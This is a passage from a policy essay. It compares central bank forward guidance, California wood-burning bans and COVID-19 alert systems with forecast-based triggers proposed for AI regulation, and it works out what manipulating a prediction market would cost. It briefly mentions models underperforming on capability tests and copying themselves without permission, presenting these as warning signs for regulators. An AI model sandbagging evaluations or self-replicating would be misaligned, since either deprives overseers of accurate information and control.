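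The Fed first raised its rate in December 2015, 20 months after unemployment passed the threshold. By then, unemployment was 5 percent (Federal Reserve, *Chair Yellen's Press Conference*, 2015). Inflation was still below 2 percent, but the Fed was reasonably confident that it would rise, and noted that its actions take time to affect the economy (Federal Reserve, 2015). It acted on a forecast combined with its own judgment of the labor market.

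### The Bank of England's 7 percent

The Bank of England made a similar promise in August 2013. It used the word "trigger" in a narrow sense, for a condition that would force it to act. The Bank of England's *Monetary policy trade-offs and forward guidance* (2013) compares this with two looser kinds of condition:

| Kind of condition | What happens when the economy meets it |
|---|---|
| Threshold | The Bank considers whether to raise the interest rate |
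| Knockout | The Bank's promise lapses, and it decides what to do |
| Trigger | The Bank starts raising the interest rate immediately |

The Bank promised not to raise its interest rate from 0.5 percent at least until unemployment fell to a threshold of 7 percent. Unemployment was 7.8 percent, and the Bank's staff estimated that it could fall to about 6.5 percent before pushing up wages too quickly. The Bank wanted to reconsider its policy somewhere between those two figures. It emphasized that 7 percent was not the lowest level of unemployment the economy could sustain.

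Any of three conditions, called knockouts, could end the promise early. One would apply if the Bank's rate-setting committee thought inflation 18 to 24 months ahead was more likely than not to be at least 2.5 percent. Members would average the probabilities for the relevant quarters. In February 2014 the Bank put the probability at about one third. This knockout is close to the forecast-based triggers proposed for AI, except that crossing the 50 percent cutoff would only have released the Bank from a promise, not imposed new obligations.

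The Bank recognized that this knockout could fail because its inflation forecast depended on its estimate of how much unused capacity the economy had. If that estimate was too high, the Bank would keep rates low for too long, and its inflation forecast would be too low to trigger the knockout. It therefore added another knockout based on other people's expectations of inflation, as measured by surveys and financial markets. AI evaluators could have the same problem, for example if they all relied on one estimate of how well a safeguard works.

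The remaining knockout concerned threats to financial stability. The Bank did not think any single indicator could measure them, so it gave the decision to a separate committee, which would have to announce its judgment publicly. A legislature could likewise name a body to judge AI dangers that nobody can measure well, instead of choosing a number.

### Choosing an indicator

Economic growth figures were too unreliable to be a better sign of recovery than unemployment. Between 1993 and 2013, first estimates showed annual growth rising above 3 percent four times, and statisticians revised two of those rises away within six months. The latest figures show five such rises, none of which appeared in the first estimates. An automatic rule based on first estimates would therefore have triggered four times, apparently always at the wrong moment.

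Statisticians publish unemployment figures every month, with a lag of about six weeks, and rarely revise them much. The Bank reported a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.3 percentage points either way, or 6.7 to 7.3 percent for a reading of 7.0 percent. Unemployment can also fall because people give up looking for work, not because they find it. The Bank accepted these faults because reaching 7 percent would only lead to a discussion. An indicator that forces a regulator to pause a company's work would have to be better.

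### How wrong the forecasts were

The Bank of England's *Inflation Report* (2013) shows that in August 2013 the Bank thought unemployment was as likely to reach 7 percent after its forecast period ended in the third quarter of 2016 as before then. In November the Bank moved the expected date forward by 18 months, as City A.M.'s *Bank of England upgrades growth forecast* reported. Outside forecasters surveyed by Reuters in January 2014 still did not expect unemployment to reach 7 percent until February 2015, according to minutes from the Bank of England (2014). Unemployment fell below 7 percent in February 2014, as the May edition of the Bank's *Inflation Report* (2014) shows.

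The date in the Bank's original forecast was therefore about two and a half years too late, and the outside forecasters' date was still a year too late about a month before the event. If a law had required some preparation to start six months before the date in the Reuters survey, the January forecast would have put that start in August 2014, six months after the event.

Productivity explains much of the error. The Bank had assumed that companies would meet rising demand partly by getting more output from existing staff. Companies hired people instead, and almost half a million more people found work in the six months after the promise (Bank of England, *Inflation Report*, February 2014). The Bank had warned in August that the date was highly uncertain because it depended on productivity, and its committee members had disagreed about why productivity was so weak.

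With unemployment at 7.1 percent and falling, the Bank announced new guidance in words. It judged that the economy still had spare capacity worth 1 to 1.5 percent of national income, and lowered its estimate of sustainable unemployment to between 6 and 6.5 percent. Inflation had already fallen to 2 percent. The Bank did not raise its interest rate until November 2017. Milliken and Schomberg (2017), in *Bank of England hikes rates for first time in a decade*, note that this increase only reversed a cut in August 2016. It returned the rate to 0.5 percent, its level when the Bank made its promise.

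| | Federal Reserve | Bank of England |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the promise | December 2012 | August 2013 |
| Unemployment at the time | 7.7 percent | 7.8 percent |
| Threshold | 6.5 percent | 7 percent |
| When the bank expected to reach it | 2015 | Even chance by the third quarter of 2016 |
| When unemployment passed it | April 2014 | February 2014 |
| First rate increase | December 2015 | November 2017 |

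### What an automatic rule would have done

If these thresholds had been automatic, both banks would have had to raise rates in the spring of 2014. Instead, each committee reviewed new evidence at regular meetings and chose to wait, the Fed for 20 months and the Bank for 45. Nobody can prove that raising rates in 2014 would have been a mistake, because neither bank did it. Both banks rejected automatic rules on the grounds that no single number captures the state of the economy. British unemployment, for example, fell sharply while the economy still had spare capacity.

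The forecasting errors did little damage because the conditions depended on measured unemployment. When unemployment fell earlier than forecast, each bank had to reconsider its policy earlier. The Fed's previous promise, which was tied to mid-2015, would have stayed in force until somebody changed it. Forecasts of AI milestones have erred in the same way, which supports using capability tests wherever a test can detect a danger in time. Forecasts are more useful where waiting does harm, which is why both banks used them for inflation.

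Yellen's defence of the 6.5 percent figure resembles the case for using compute as a first filter. Officials can use a crude number to decide the clear cases with little effort, as long as they stop relying on it when the decision is close.

Neither of these two committees followed its published number every time, although both had announced their figures prominently. That counts against the worry, raised by critics of advisory forecasts, that officials always will. But the Bank of England acknowledged that a threshold might influence people less than a trigger, because it left them less certain what the Bank would do. When the Fed dropped its number, one member of its committee, Narayana Kocherlakota, dissented, questioning whether the new wording showed enough commitment to getting inflation back up to 2 percent. An AI company might likewise put off expensive preparations if crossing a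 threshold would only lead its regulator to reconsider.

### The inflation the Bank of England missed

British unemployment turned out better than the Bank had forecast, but the Bank's later inflation forecasts erred in a more harmful direction. According to the Economics Observatory's *Why did the Bank of England need a review*, the Bank seriously underestimated how much the energy crisis after Russia's invasion of Ukraine would raise prices, and at first assumed that the surge would be temporary. It then had to raise interest rates further and faster than it had signalled and was heavily criticised, according to City A.M.'s *Bank of England commits to ‘once in a generation’ reform*.

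The Economics Observatory suggests that the Bank had put too much faith in "anchored expectations", the idea that people would go on expecting low inflation. In 2013 the Bank had used such expectations to check its forecast. Assuming they will stay anchored is riskier, because they may hold steady until inflation has already risen and so give no warning. Regulators could make a similar mistake if they treat the absence of AI accidents as a sign of safety.

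In July 2023 the Bank of England announced that Bernanke, who had run the Fed when it experimented with thresholds, would review its forecasting. His report, Bernanke (2024), *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, makes 12 recommendations under three themes: better infrastructure for forecasting and analysis, a process that better supports the rate-setting committee's decisions, and clearer use of forecasts to explain those decisions to the public. The Bank welcomed the review and committed to reform. The review treats forecasts as an aid to the committee's decisions, and none of its themes involves making them binding or giving them up.

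A later evaluation, *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025), finds that despite the large errors, the Bank's inflation forecasts were still accurate compared with common benchmarks. The criticism can also be right. If a simple benchmark underpredicts inflation by seven percentage points and the Bank underpredicts it by six, the Bank has the better forecast but will still raise rates far too late.

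Abaluck's plan would count AI evaluators' forecasts only if the evaluators match or beat superforecasters. Passing that test shows that no better forecast is available, but not that the forecast is accurate enough to justify a pause. This is especially true during an unusual event, when every forecaster may miss the same thing. A regulator should therefore also cap the absolute size of the errors it will tolerate, with a higher cap for requiring monthly reports than for requiring a pause.

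### Binding policy to a forecast of national income

Some economists would replace the inflation target with a target for nominal GDP, the total value of a country's output at current prices. Svensson describes a 1994 proposal by Hall and Mankiw for a central bank to set policy so that outside forecasters' consensus for nominal GDP meets the target, instead of relying on its own forecast. A market could also supply the forecast, through contracts that pay out according to the GDP figure that statisticians later publish.

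Svensson rejects relying on outsiders' forecasts because of the circularity that Woodford identified in 1994 and later analysed with Bernanke. A market would respond to news faster than a survey, but its traders would have as much reason as survey respondents to anticipate the bank's actions.

In 2013 the Bank of England considered using nominal GDP itself as an indicator, and its objections were mostly practical. The first figures appear two months after each quarter ends, and statisticians often revise them substantially much later. Few people follow them. The Bank also did not know which growth rate to choose. Nominal GDP had grown by about 5 percent a year before the financial crisis and by about 2.5 percent in the years just before 2013. If weak demand was holding back productivity, 5 percent was roughly the right goal. If the cause was something else, such as damaged banks, aiming for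 5 percent could push inflation further above its target. Even with a perfect forecast of nominal GDP, the Bank would not have known which cutoff to use.

A central bank that targets the level of nominal GDP instead of its growth rate has to make up for past misses, a feature that could be useful for AI regulation. If the target path rises 5 percent a year and nominal GDP grows only 2.5 percent in the first year, it must grow about 7.6 percent in the second to get back on the path. A risk budget would similarly require a company to offset higher risk in earlier months with lower risk later, whereas a monthly cap, like a growth target, takes no account of the past. If a company had a budget of 18 percentage points for 18 months and used two points in each of the first six, it would have six points left for the remaining 12 months, or half a point a month.

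### Forecasts in budget rules

A government sets taxes and spending before it knows how the economy will perform, so a law that limits next year's deficit has to use a forecast. Unlike a central bank choosing an interest rate, the government may gain directly from an overly optimistic forecast.

Suppose a law requires spending cuts whenever the forecast deficit is above 3 percent of national income. If national income is £1,000 billion and the forecast deficit is £33 billion, or 3.3 percent, the government must cut £3 billion. But if the government raises its growth forecast by one percentage point and taxes take 40 percent of the extra income, the forecast deficit falls to £29 billion, or about 2.9 percent, and no cuts are required. Nobody could easily show that the government had cheated, because honest forecasters can differ by that much. The Bank of England found that even the official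 figures for past growth rose by an average of 0.2 points after revision.

Everyone can see the true deficit when the year ends, but by then the government has spent the money. Lawmakers could discourage overspending by deducting any overshoot from the next year's limit, much as a nominal GDP target makes up for past misses. They could not do this with a cap on AI catastrophe risk. Under a 1 percent cap, for example, a company could comply by lowering its estimate from 1.1 to 0.9 percent, and a month without a catastrophe would be almost no evidence of which figure was right.

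Lawmakers can also give the forecasting to an independent body, as Britain does for its budget with the Office for Budget Responsibility. The office's *Forward guidance by the Monetary Policy Committee* (2013) compared the office's forecasts with the conditions the Bank of England had set, which gave the public a second opinion on when the Bank's promise might end. An independent forecaster has less reason to bias its forecasts, but it can still be wrong, as the forecasters in the Reuters survey were by a year even though they had no interest rate policy to defend.

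AI companies under a risk cap would be in the same position as the government in this example, so they should not supply the deciding estimate. The same concern applies, to a lesser extent, to the EU's code of practice, under which companies estimate when their own models will reach the next risk tier. An outside forecaster could publish its own dates for the same tiers, and regulators could ask companies to explain any large difference between the two sets of dates.

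### How far the comparison with AI holds

Central banks can check their forecasts often. Statisticians publish official inflation figures every month, less than a month after the period they cover, and do not revise them. A bank that publishes a forecast every quarter has 40 to check after a decade, although consecutive forecasts cover overlapping periods and share many errors. Forecasters could build a comparable record by predicting how AI models will do on hacking tests, but not by predicting an AI takeover.

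The British government sets the 2 percent inflation target and the Bank of England decides how to reach it, so elected politicians choose the goal and experts do the forecasting. Legislators could divide the work the same way for AI by choosing the acceptable level of risk themselves. But central banks aim at something they can measure. The public can see whether inflation is 2 percent, whereas it would have to take an assessor's word that a company's risk was 1 percent.

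Most errors in monetary policy are reversible, though they can be painful. The Bank of England cut its rate by a quarter of a percentage point in 2016 and reversed the cut 15 months later. An AI regulator can lift an unnecessary pause, but it can't recall a dangerous model once anyone can download it. This difference weakens the argument for copying central banks' thresholds exactly. A committee that meets every month can safely treat a threshold as a prompt to reconsider its policy, because delaying a rate rise by a few months rarely does lasting harm. Where delay might do irreversible harm, a duty that starts by default when the threshold is reached makes more sense.

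Responsibility is also much clearer at a central bank, where one committee makes the forecast, sets the interest rate and publishes its reasons. Under the AI proposals, assessors would estimate the risk, a government would set the limit, and companies would choose how to stay below it. After a disaster, each could plausibly blame the others. A central bank also controls the interest rate on its currency, while a country that pauses its AI companies has no control over foreign ones.

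AI regulators may learn most from how the banks combined a promise with knockouts. A regulator could promise not to impose new security duties until a company's models reach the hacking tier in METR's template. The promise would lapse early if forecasters put the chance of a major AI-assisted attack above a set cutoff, if companies reported a serious incident, or if a body such as AISI declared a danger that the tests had missed. Companies would know roughly what to expect, and a high forecast would allow the regulator to act without forcing it to. The cutoff would have to be far below the Bank's 50 percent, since the break-even figure for a disaster can be less than 1 percent. A cutoff that low might trigger the knockout often, which would give companies little reason to rely on the promise.

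## What public health rules tied to forecasts show

Air pollution officials in parts of California must ban wood fires when they predict that fine particles will reach a set level, whereas central bankers can choose how to respond to a forecast. Anyone who lights a fire during a ban may be fined. Officials imposed far more expensive restrictions during the COVID-19 pandemic, but the best-known rules relied on measurements rather than forecasts. Forecasts of new cases were least reliable when cases were rising quickly, which is when accurate forecasts would have been most useful for triggering restrictions.

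### Wood fires on smoky days

Mountains surround California's San Joaquin Valley, and there is little wind to clear the smoke that collects there in winter. The main concern is PM2.5, particles no more than 2.5 micrometres across, which can harm the heart and lungs. From November through February, the local air district announces each day, county by county, whether residents may burn wood. The Valley Air District's *Rule 4901 Wood Burning Fireplaces and Wood Burning Heaters* (2023) sets the cutoffs, in micrograms of PM2.5 per cubic metre of air:

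| Counties | Ban on fireplaces and unregistered stoves | Ban on registered stoves as well |
|---|---|---|
| Fresno, Kern and Madera | Forecast of 12 or more | Forecast above 35 |
| The valley's other five counties | Forecast of 20 or more | Forecast above 65 |

The district must announce a ban whenever the forecast reaches the cutoff. Homes are exempt if they have no natural gas service or no other source of heat, including during a power or gas outage. A pause in AI development would need similar exemptions, since a company should still be able to fix a security flaw in a model people are using.

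Residents can register a stove that meets federal emission standards and use it on moderately polluted days. This exemption adds little pollution. According to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the district estimated that lowering the cutoff for unregistered devices from 30 to 20 would cut winter emissions by 3.33 tons a day. Letting registered stoves burn at forecasts between 30 and 65 would add back 0.065 tons, about 2 percent of that reduction. An AI law could also exempt companies with certified safeguards from the milder duties, but nobody can yet certify an AI safeguard as reliably as a laboratory can measure smoke from a stove.

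The rule also has a provision for tightening the cutoffs, which takes effect once the EPA approves it. If the EPA finds that the valley has missed a federal air quality requirement, the stricter cutoffs will apply in all eight counties. After a second failure, the lower cutoff will drop from 12 to 11. Forecasts determine what residents may do the next day, but the valley's record of meeting federal requirements can change the cutoffs without another vote.

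The San Francisco Bay Area has a simpler rule, with one cutoff for the whole region. In October 2025 the Bay Area Air District (2025) lowered it from 35 to 25 micrograms, and expected 19 to 41 wood-fire bans a year instead of the usual 15. Like AI companies under a forecast-based trigger, residents know the cutoff in advance but not how often it will affect them. On February 4, 2026, the Bay Area Air District (2026) banned wood fires for the following day because still air was trapping smoke near the ground. The district can give up to three days' notice. Penalties are mild, with a first offender able to take a course on wood smoke or pay $100, and a second offence costing $500.

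Enforcement depends partly on neighbours reporting suspected burning. In the San Joaquin Valley, residents made more than 260 complaints in the winter of 2025–26, according to the Valley Air District's *Actions by the Governing Board* (2026). They also visited the web page with the daily announcement more than 189,000 times. The district's *Winter Residential Wood Smoke Reduction Program* (2025) explains that it sends violators a notice and pays people to replace their stoves. It has issued more than 32,200 vouchers since 2009, worth about $2,200 each on average. These payments make it harder to tell how much the bans have improved the valley's air.

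### Did the bans make people healthier?

The valley's bans became mandatory in 2003, with a cutoff of about 65 micrograms. In *Effectiveness of Residential Wood-Burning Regulation on Decreasing Particulate Matter Levels and Hospitalizations*, Yap and Garcia compared the three winters before the change with the three after it. They estimated daily pollution in each postal area from the nearest monitors and matched it with hospital admissions.

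After adjusting for differences between the years, Yap and Garcia found that PM2.5 fell by 12 percent. Among people aged 65 and over, admissions for cardiovascular disease fell by 7 percent (95 percent interval, 3 to 11 percent), and admissions for ischemic heart disease, in which too little blood reaches the heart, fell by 16 percent. They estimated that the rule had prevented 311 cardiovascular admissions in this age group. They found no statistically significant effect on chronic lung disease, or on any of these conditions among people aged 45 to 64.

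The study is encouraging but doesn't isolate the effect of the bans, because it has no comparison region and the 2003 reform included other measures against wood smoke. Before adjustment, the rate of cardiovascular admissions among older people fell by 47 percent, from 152 to 81 per 1,000. Either the records or something with a much larger effect than the rule must have changed, and a small error in adjusting for that change could account for the whole 7 percent. Yap and Garcia also adjusted for whether a ban was in force on each day, so the 12 percent figure compares the two periods and doesn't directly measure a ban's same-day effect. Both worked for the California Air Resources Board, which funded the study. The board's *Hospital admissions drop and air quality improves with fireplace, wood burning restrictions* adds that neighbouring Sacramento met the federal PM2.5 standard largely because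 residents obeyed a similar rule.

False alarms seem to have been common. In the three winters after the reform, the valley had 100 days with a ban, but on average only 12 days when pollution reached the level meant to trigger one. Some of the other days may have stayed cleaner because people stopped burning wood, and the study doesn't separate those days from forecasting errors. Residents put up with the bans anyway, and the district later lowered the cutoff.

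A wood-burning ban can change the pollution that was forecast, so these forecasts have the same circularity as one that triggers an AI pause. The effect is limited, however. Yap and Garcia cite an estimate that wood smoke made up about 18 percent of Fresno's winter PM2.5 in 2003–04. If a ban removed all of that share, pollution would fall below the Bay Area's cutoff of 25 micrograms on days forecast at between 25 and 30.5, making the forecast look wrong. On worse days, the air would stay above the cutoff even with the ban. Chemists can also estimate how much of the pollution came from wood, which helps forecasters work out what would have happened without a ban, but an AI regulator would have no such test.

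### Germany's measured trigger

German officials tied COVID-19 restrictions to the seven-day incidence, the number of new infections reported per 100,000 people in a week. For several months, an incidence of 50 was the cutoff for tightening or relaxing restrictions, as *The research on the dynamics of the Corona pandemic in Germany* describes. In 2021 a federal law known as the emergency brake required stricter measures in districts where the incidence passed 100. The rules required no forecasts, but the cutoffs were still controversial. More testing finds more infections, so a district could pass a cutoff without becoming more dangerous.

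*Effectiveness of extended shutdown measures during the ´Bundesnotbremse´* compared the weeks before and after the federal rule. Incidence was rising in every age group before the rule and falling in every age group afterwards. Germany was also vaccinating people, so this comparison can't fully separate the effect of the rule from that of vaccination. Hamburg had imposed a curfew and strict limits on contact three weeks before the federal rule, which made no significant difference there. If vaccination alone had caused the national decline, Hamburg's infections would probably have started falling at the same time as the rest of the country's.

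The study therefore supports the restrictions more than it supports tying them to the federal cutoff. Hamburg's officials acted before the cutoff required them to, and the other states might have done better by doing the same.

### Austin's forecast-based cutoffs

Officials in Austin, Texas, used forecasts to choose the cutoffs for their COVID-19 alert system, but used measurements to decide when to act. Yang, Sürer and colleagues (2021) describe the system, which some of them helped to run, in *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity*. It had four stages, from mild advice to a stay-at-home order, and the city moved between them when the seven-day average of new COVID-19 hospital admissions crossed a cutoff.

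Yang and colleagues considered admissions the best early sign of trouble. Reported cases depended on how many people could get a test, and deaths came about three weeks too late. They simulated 300 possible epidemics and searched for cutoffs that would keep the number of intensive-care patients within the city's 331 beds at least 95 percent of the time. Among the cutoffs that achieved this, they chose those with the lowest social cost, counting a day in each stage as ten times as costly as a day in the stage below. The results were 10, 20 and 120 admissions a day. They then compared these cutoffs with other rules on a fresh set of 300 simulations:

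| Rule | Median days in the strictest stage | Chance of running out of intensive-care beds |
|---|---|---|
| Austin's cutoffs | 14 | 2.7 percent |
| The same method with two stages instead of four | 65 | 1.7 percent |
| French cutoffs, based on occupied intensive-care beds | 39 | 38 percent |
| Harvard cutoffs, based on new cases | 42 | 0 percent |

The French rule reacted too late because patients often reach intensive care only after the surge is well under way. The Harvard rule was safe but required longer lockdowns. Austin's rule had an advantage in this comparison because it was tested with the same model used to choose its cutoffs. The tenfold cost assigned to each stage was also a judgment, and a different figure could have led to different cutoffs.

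In October 2020 Austin's hospitals reduced their estimate of available intensive-care beds from 331 to 200, because they had more patients with other illnesses and too few staff. Yang and colleagues reran the model and found that the two strictest stages should start earlier. The city worried that moving the cutoffs would undermine public trust, so it didn't announce the change until admissions began to rise. It entered the strictest stage on December 23, and the number of intensive-care patients peaked just below 200 on January 12.

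The strictest stage lasted 48 days. The October simulations had projected 14 days, with a 90 percent interval from 0 to 16, although they assumed 331 beds. The cutoffs still worked when the forecasts behind them were badly out of date, because the city could count admissions every day and the modellers checked their assumptions every week. An earlier Austin study, *Timing social distancing to avert unmanageable COVID-19 hospital surges*, had acknowledged that nobody could predict how far people would tire of restrictions. A trigger based on measured admissions would respond to that fatigue without anyone predicting it.

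By March 2021, Austin's county had 73 COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 residents, compared with 161 in Texas as a whole. The alert system can't explain the whole difference. *Disproportionate impacts of COVID-19 in a large US city* estimates that about 24 percent of the county's residents had caught the virus by June 2021, compared with 32 percent of Texans. Fewer infections would explain a death rate about a quarter lower, but the county's rate was less than half the state's. The rest of the gap must come from other differences, such as residents' age and health or the quality of care.

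An AI regulator could choose a capability cutoff in a similar way. Suppose a company needs four months to secure its computers before its models reach METR's eight-hour hacking tier. With task lengths doubling every seven months, work should start at 5.4 hours. But if simulations put a 5 percent chance on a doubling time shorter than four months, a regulator who wants 95 percent assurance should set the cutoff at:

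8 / 2^(4/4) = 4 hours

Forecasters would help choose this number, but a test result would trigger the duty. If progress sped up, models would reach four hours sooner, but the margin would then have to be larger.

### The forecasts that failed at turning points

Many forecasts of COVID-19 cases were available for a rule to use as a trigger. In April 2020, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the COVID-19 Forecast Hub. By May 2022, the Hub had collected more than 92 million predictions from over 90 teams, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*. Each week it combined the latest forecasts into a single forecast, called an ensemble, which the CDC published.

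In *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) found that the ensemble, a combined forecast, predicted deaths more accurately than every model that contributed to it. This is good evidence for aggregation, and it comes from a real emergency instead of a forecasting contest.

Cases were much harder to forecast. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) examined 9.7 million forecasts of cases one to four weeks ahead. It compared each team's forecasts with a baseline in which weekly cases stayed at the previous week's level. Only seven of 22 teams beat this baseline at the state level. The ensemble was one of them, but it too was less accurate four weeks ahead than one week ahead.

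The largest errors came when cases were changing quickly. Each forecast included a 95 percent interval, a range that should contain the actual number 19 times out of 20. As the winter wave began in November 2020, the ensemble's range for state cases contained the actual number less than half the time, even one week ahead. Forecasts of a rise were most common at the peak, when cases were about to fall. In the last forecasts the CDC published, in December 2021 as the Omicron variant spread, the ranges missed the actual number in most places for every week from one to four weeks ahead.

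These errors would have been especially harmful if the forecasts had been used to trigger restrictions. Suppose a state has 1,000 cases a week, cases are growing by 50 percent a week, and restrictions start at 2,000. Cases will pass the cutoff in the second week, at 2,250. A good forecast would give two weeks' warning, but the baseline would give none because it always repeats the latest count. Most teams did worse than this baseline overall, so a state would have gained little by replacing measured cases with a typical team's forecast, and would have added a new source of false alarms.

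The difference between cases and deaths suggests that forecasts are more reliable when forecasters can start from an earlier measurement. People who will die in the next few weeks have mostly caught the virus already, and many appear in the case counts. Forecasters of new cases have no comparable early signal. In AI, forecasting how a company's next model will score on a hacking test is like forecasting deaths if the model is already in training and has taken preliminary tests. Forecasters of the first major AI-assisted attack have much less evidence to work from.

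The Hub also produced an ensemble that gave more weight to teams with good records, but it was no better than the simple median, probably because the records were short and teams came and went. The most accurate forecaster by most measures stopped submitting in June 2021, before the Delta wave. Losing the best forecaster could matter far more under the AI Futures Project's risk cap, which would rely on only a few assessors.

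The Hub's teams were also answering somewhat different questions. The Hub asked them to allow for every possible change in policy and behaviour, but Cramer and colleagues found that most teams assumed a particular course of events. Of the 28 death models evaluated, only seven explicitly assumed that social distancing and other behaviour would change during the forecast period. An AI regulator that didn't specify whether forecasters should assume a pause could also receive forecasts based on different assumptions, and averaging them would hide those differences.

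The CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021 after repeated failures during surges. Stopping was easy because the forecasts only informed people. If a law had tied business closures to the ensemble, the rule would have lost its indicator during the Omicron wave, or officials would have had to keep using numbers they knew were unreliable. A law with a forecast-based trigger should therefore specify a substitute, such as a measured quantity, and who decides when to switch to it. Lopez and colleagues recommend combining case forecasts with other evidence, including hospital admissions and deaths. Austin had already used forecasts alongside measured data. Its task force published forecasts of hospital demand three weeks ahead but kept measured admissions as the trigger for each stage. *Real-time pandemic surveillance using hospital admissions and mobility data* credits the forecasts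 with guiding local decisions.

### Which AI duties resemble a wood-burning ban

California's bans suit a forecast-based trigger for several reasons. Officials forecast only a few days ahead and find out the next day how polluted the air was. Over a 120-day winter in the valley's eight counties, they can check 960 forecasts, although neighbouring counties share much of the same weather. After a false alarm, a household has usually just gone an evening without a fire. Everyone also knows the cutoff beforehand, as with the relief funds that Coughlan de Perez and colleagues designed.

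AI duties share these features to very different degrees. Suppose one law requires monthly reports when forecasters expect a company's next model to pass a hacking test within three months, and another requires a pause when they see too high a risk of catastrophe within a year:

| | Wood-burning ban | Monthly reports | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from forecast to outcome | One to three days | Up to three months | Up to a year |
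| When officials can check the forecast | The next day | When the model takes the test | Perhaps never |
| Cost of a false alarm | An evening without a fire | Some paperwork | Possibly billions of dollars |
| What ends the duty | A change in the weather | The test result | A lower forecast |
| Can lawmakers fix the cutoff in advance? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The reporting duty resembles the burn ban in most respects, but forecasters would build up a record much more slowly because a regulator supervising ten companies might get only 40 results a year. Monthly reports also impose a small enough burden that lawmakers could tie them to a forecast of catastrophe, even though nobody could check that forecast in time.

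An AI pause triggered by a forecast has only the fixed cutoff in common with a burn ban. That is the easiest condition to meet, and it doesn't make the forecast more accurate. Making the pause as brief as a burn ban wouldn't help much. A one-day ban on wood fires is useful because wind or rain will soon clear the air, but a dangerous model will be just as dangerous after a week unless somebody has used the time to examine it or improve its safeguards. A short pause could work if auditors were ready to start at once and the law specified what they had to check before work resumed.

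Austin's experience suggests tying duties this expensive to measured events. The city's strictest stage cost far more than a burn ban, and the city tied it to measured admissions, using forecasts to decide how early to act. An AI pause could similarly depend on a measured warning sign, such as a model copying itself without permission or a serious security breach. This works only if the warning leaves enough time to respond. Intensive care in Austin peaked 20 days after the city entered its strictest stage, and its hospitals nearly ran out of beds. If an AI system could go from the first measurable warning to irreversible harm before a company could respond, a regulator would have to act on forecasts despite their poor record, or impose the expensive safeguards on every model above a fixed cutoff.

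## Can interested parties move the trigger?

A household in the San Joaquin Valley that wants to light a fire can do little to change the district's pollution forecast. An AI company facing a pause would have more options. It could trade in a prediction market, press an assessor, or leave a worrying experiment out of the records it hands over. Rivals and campaigners who want the company to stop could push the forecast the other way. Companies can also try to get around compute thresholds and capability tests, but fewer people can move those indicators. The costs and chances of detection below are rough judgments:

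| Indicator | Who could move it | How | Cost to them | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The company | Stop just below the cutoff, or report too little | A weaker model, or a fine | High for false reports |
| Test score | The company | Make the model underperform, or test it carelessly | Low | Moderate, if outsiders can train the model further |
| Market price | Anyone with money | Trade, or tamper with the source that settles the contract | Often small | High for an odd price, low for the motive |
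| Assessors' estimate | Companies, governments and the assessors | Influence appointments, withhold information, exaggerate | Low | Low |
| AI forecast | The company and the forecasting model's developer | Bias the model, or hide records | Low | Low to moderate |

The AI Futures Project thinks corruption is easier to catch under limits on computation, because a company has either broken the limit or not. A risk estimate is a judgment, so even if it is biased, nobody can prove that the assessor did not believe it.

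### What it costs to move a market price

A market on whether one AI company will cause a disaster would probably have few traders, so a buyer might find nobody willing to sell. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) proposed a remedy called a market scoring rule, which works as an automated market maker (a program that always offers to trade) when there are many traders and as a scoring rule that rewards accuracy when there is only one. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) found that the logarithmic version suits conditional forecasts, because a bet on harm given no pause does not change the market's probability of a pause.

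Let Y and N be the numbers of "yes" and "no" contracts that traders hold, each paying $1 if it turns out to be right. The price of "yes" is:

e^(Y/b) / (e^(Y/b) + e^(N/b))

Each trader pays the amount by which the trade raises this quantity:

b × ln(e^(Y/b) + e^(N/b))

The market's sponsor sets the liquidity, b. A larger b makes the price harder to move but exposes the sponsor to larger losses. Someone who wants to lower the price of "yes" buys "no" contracts, which leaves Y unchanged, so the cost simplifies to b × ln(old price / new price).

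Suppose a company must pause whenever the price is 10 percent or more. The price is 12 percent and b is $100,000. Pushing the price down to 8 percent costs:

$100,000 × ln(0.12 / 0.08) ≈ $40,500

The buyer gets about 45,000 "no" contracts. If no disaster happens, they pay out $45,000, for a profit of about $4,400. If a disaster does happen, the buyer loses the whole $40,500. If 12 percent was the right probability, the expected loss is:

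0.12 × $40,547 − 0.88 × $4,445 ≈ $950

So 88 percent of the time, the manipulator makes a profit and looks like someone who placed a sensible bet.

If a six-week pause would cost the company $50 million in profit, avoiding it is worth more than 50,000 times the expected loss. Making the market deeper would not close this gap, because b would have to be about $5.2 billion for the expected loss to reach $50 million, and the sponsor could then lose about $11 billion if the disaster happened.

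Manipulation is cheapest when the price is already near the cutoff. Moving the price from 10.5 to 9.9 percent costs about $5,900 up front, but the expected loss is only about $20. Pushing a low price up takes less money than pushing it down. A rival who wanted to trigger the pause could raise the price from 8 to 12 percent for about $4,400.

*We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* suggests that AI companies could sponsor such markets, since they have the money and want the information. That may be reasonable for markets on jobs and wages, the main subject of the proposal. But if a market could trigger a pause, the sponsoring company would influence how much it costs to manipulate its own regulation, because that cost depends partly on how much money the sponsor puts into the market.

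### Whether other traders correct the price

These figures assume that nobody trades against the company. If other traders restored the price to 12 percent every day for six weeks and the company pushed it back down each time, the company would expect to lose about $40,000 and would have to put up $1.7 million. Both sums are small compared with the $50 million a pause would cost, but the price would be above the cutoff for part of each day, which might be enough to trigger the duty.

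Manipulators can even make a market more accurate. *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) models a market in which one trader wants a particular price and the others are unsure which price it is. The others allow for the bias they expect, so on average it has no effect on the price. The manipulator's bad trades also make information more profitable, so other traders have a reason to learn more.

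Early laboratory experiments supported this view. In a 2006 experiment by Hanson, Oprea and Porter, some traders earned a bonus for a higher price, but the other traders knew about the bonus and corrected for it. Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, point out that manipulators in such experiments still bore their own trading losses. Such losses would matter little to a company trying to avoid a pause.

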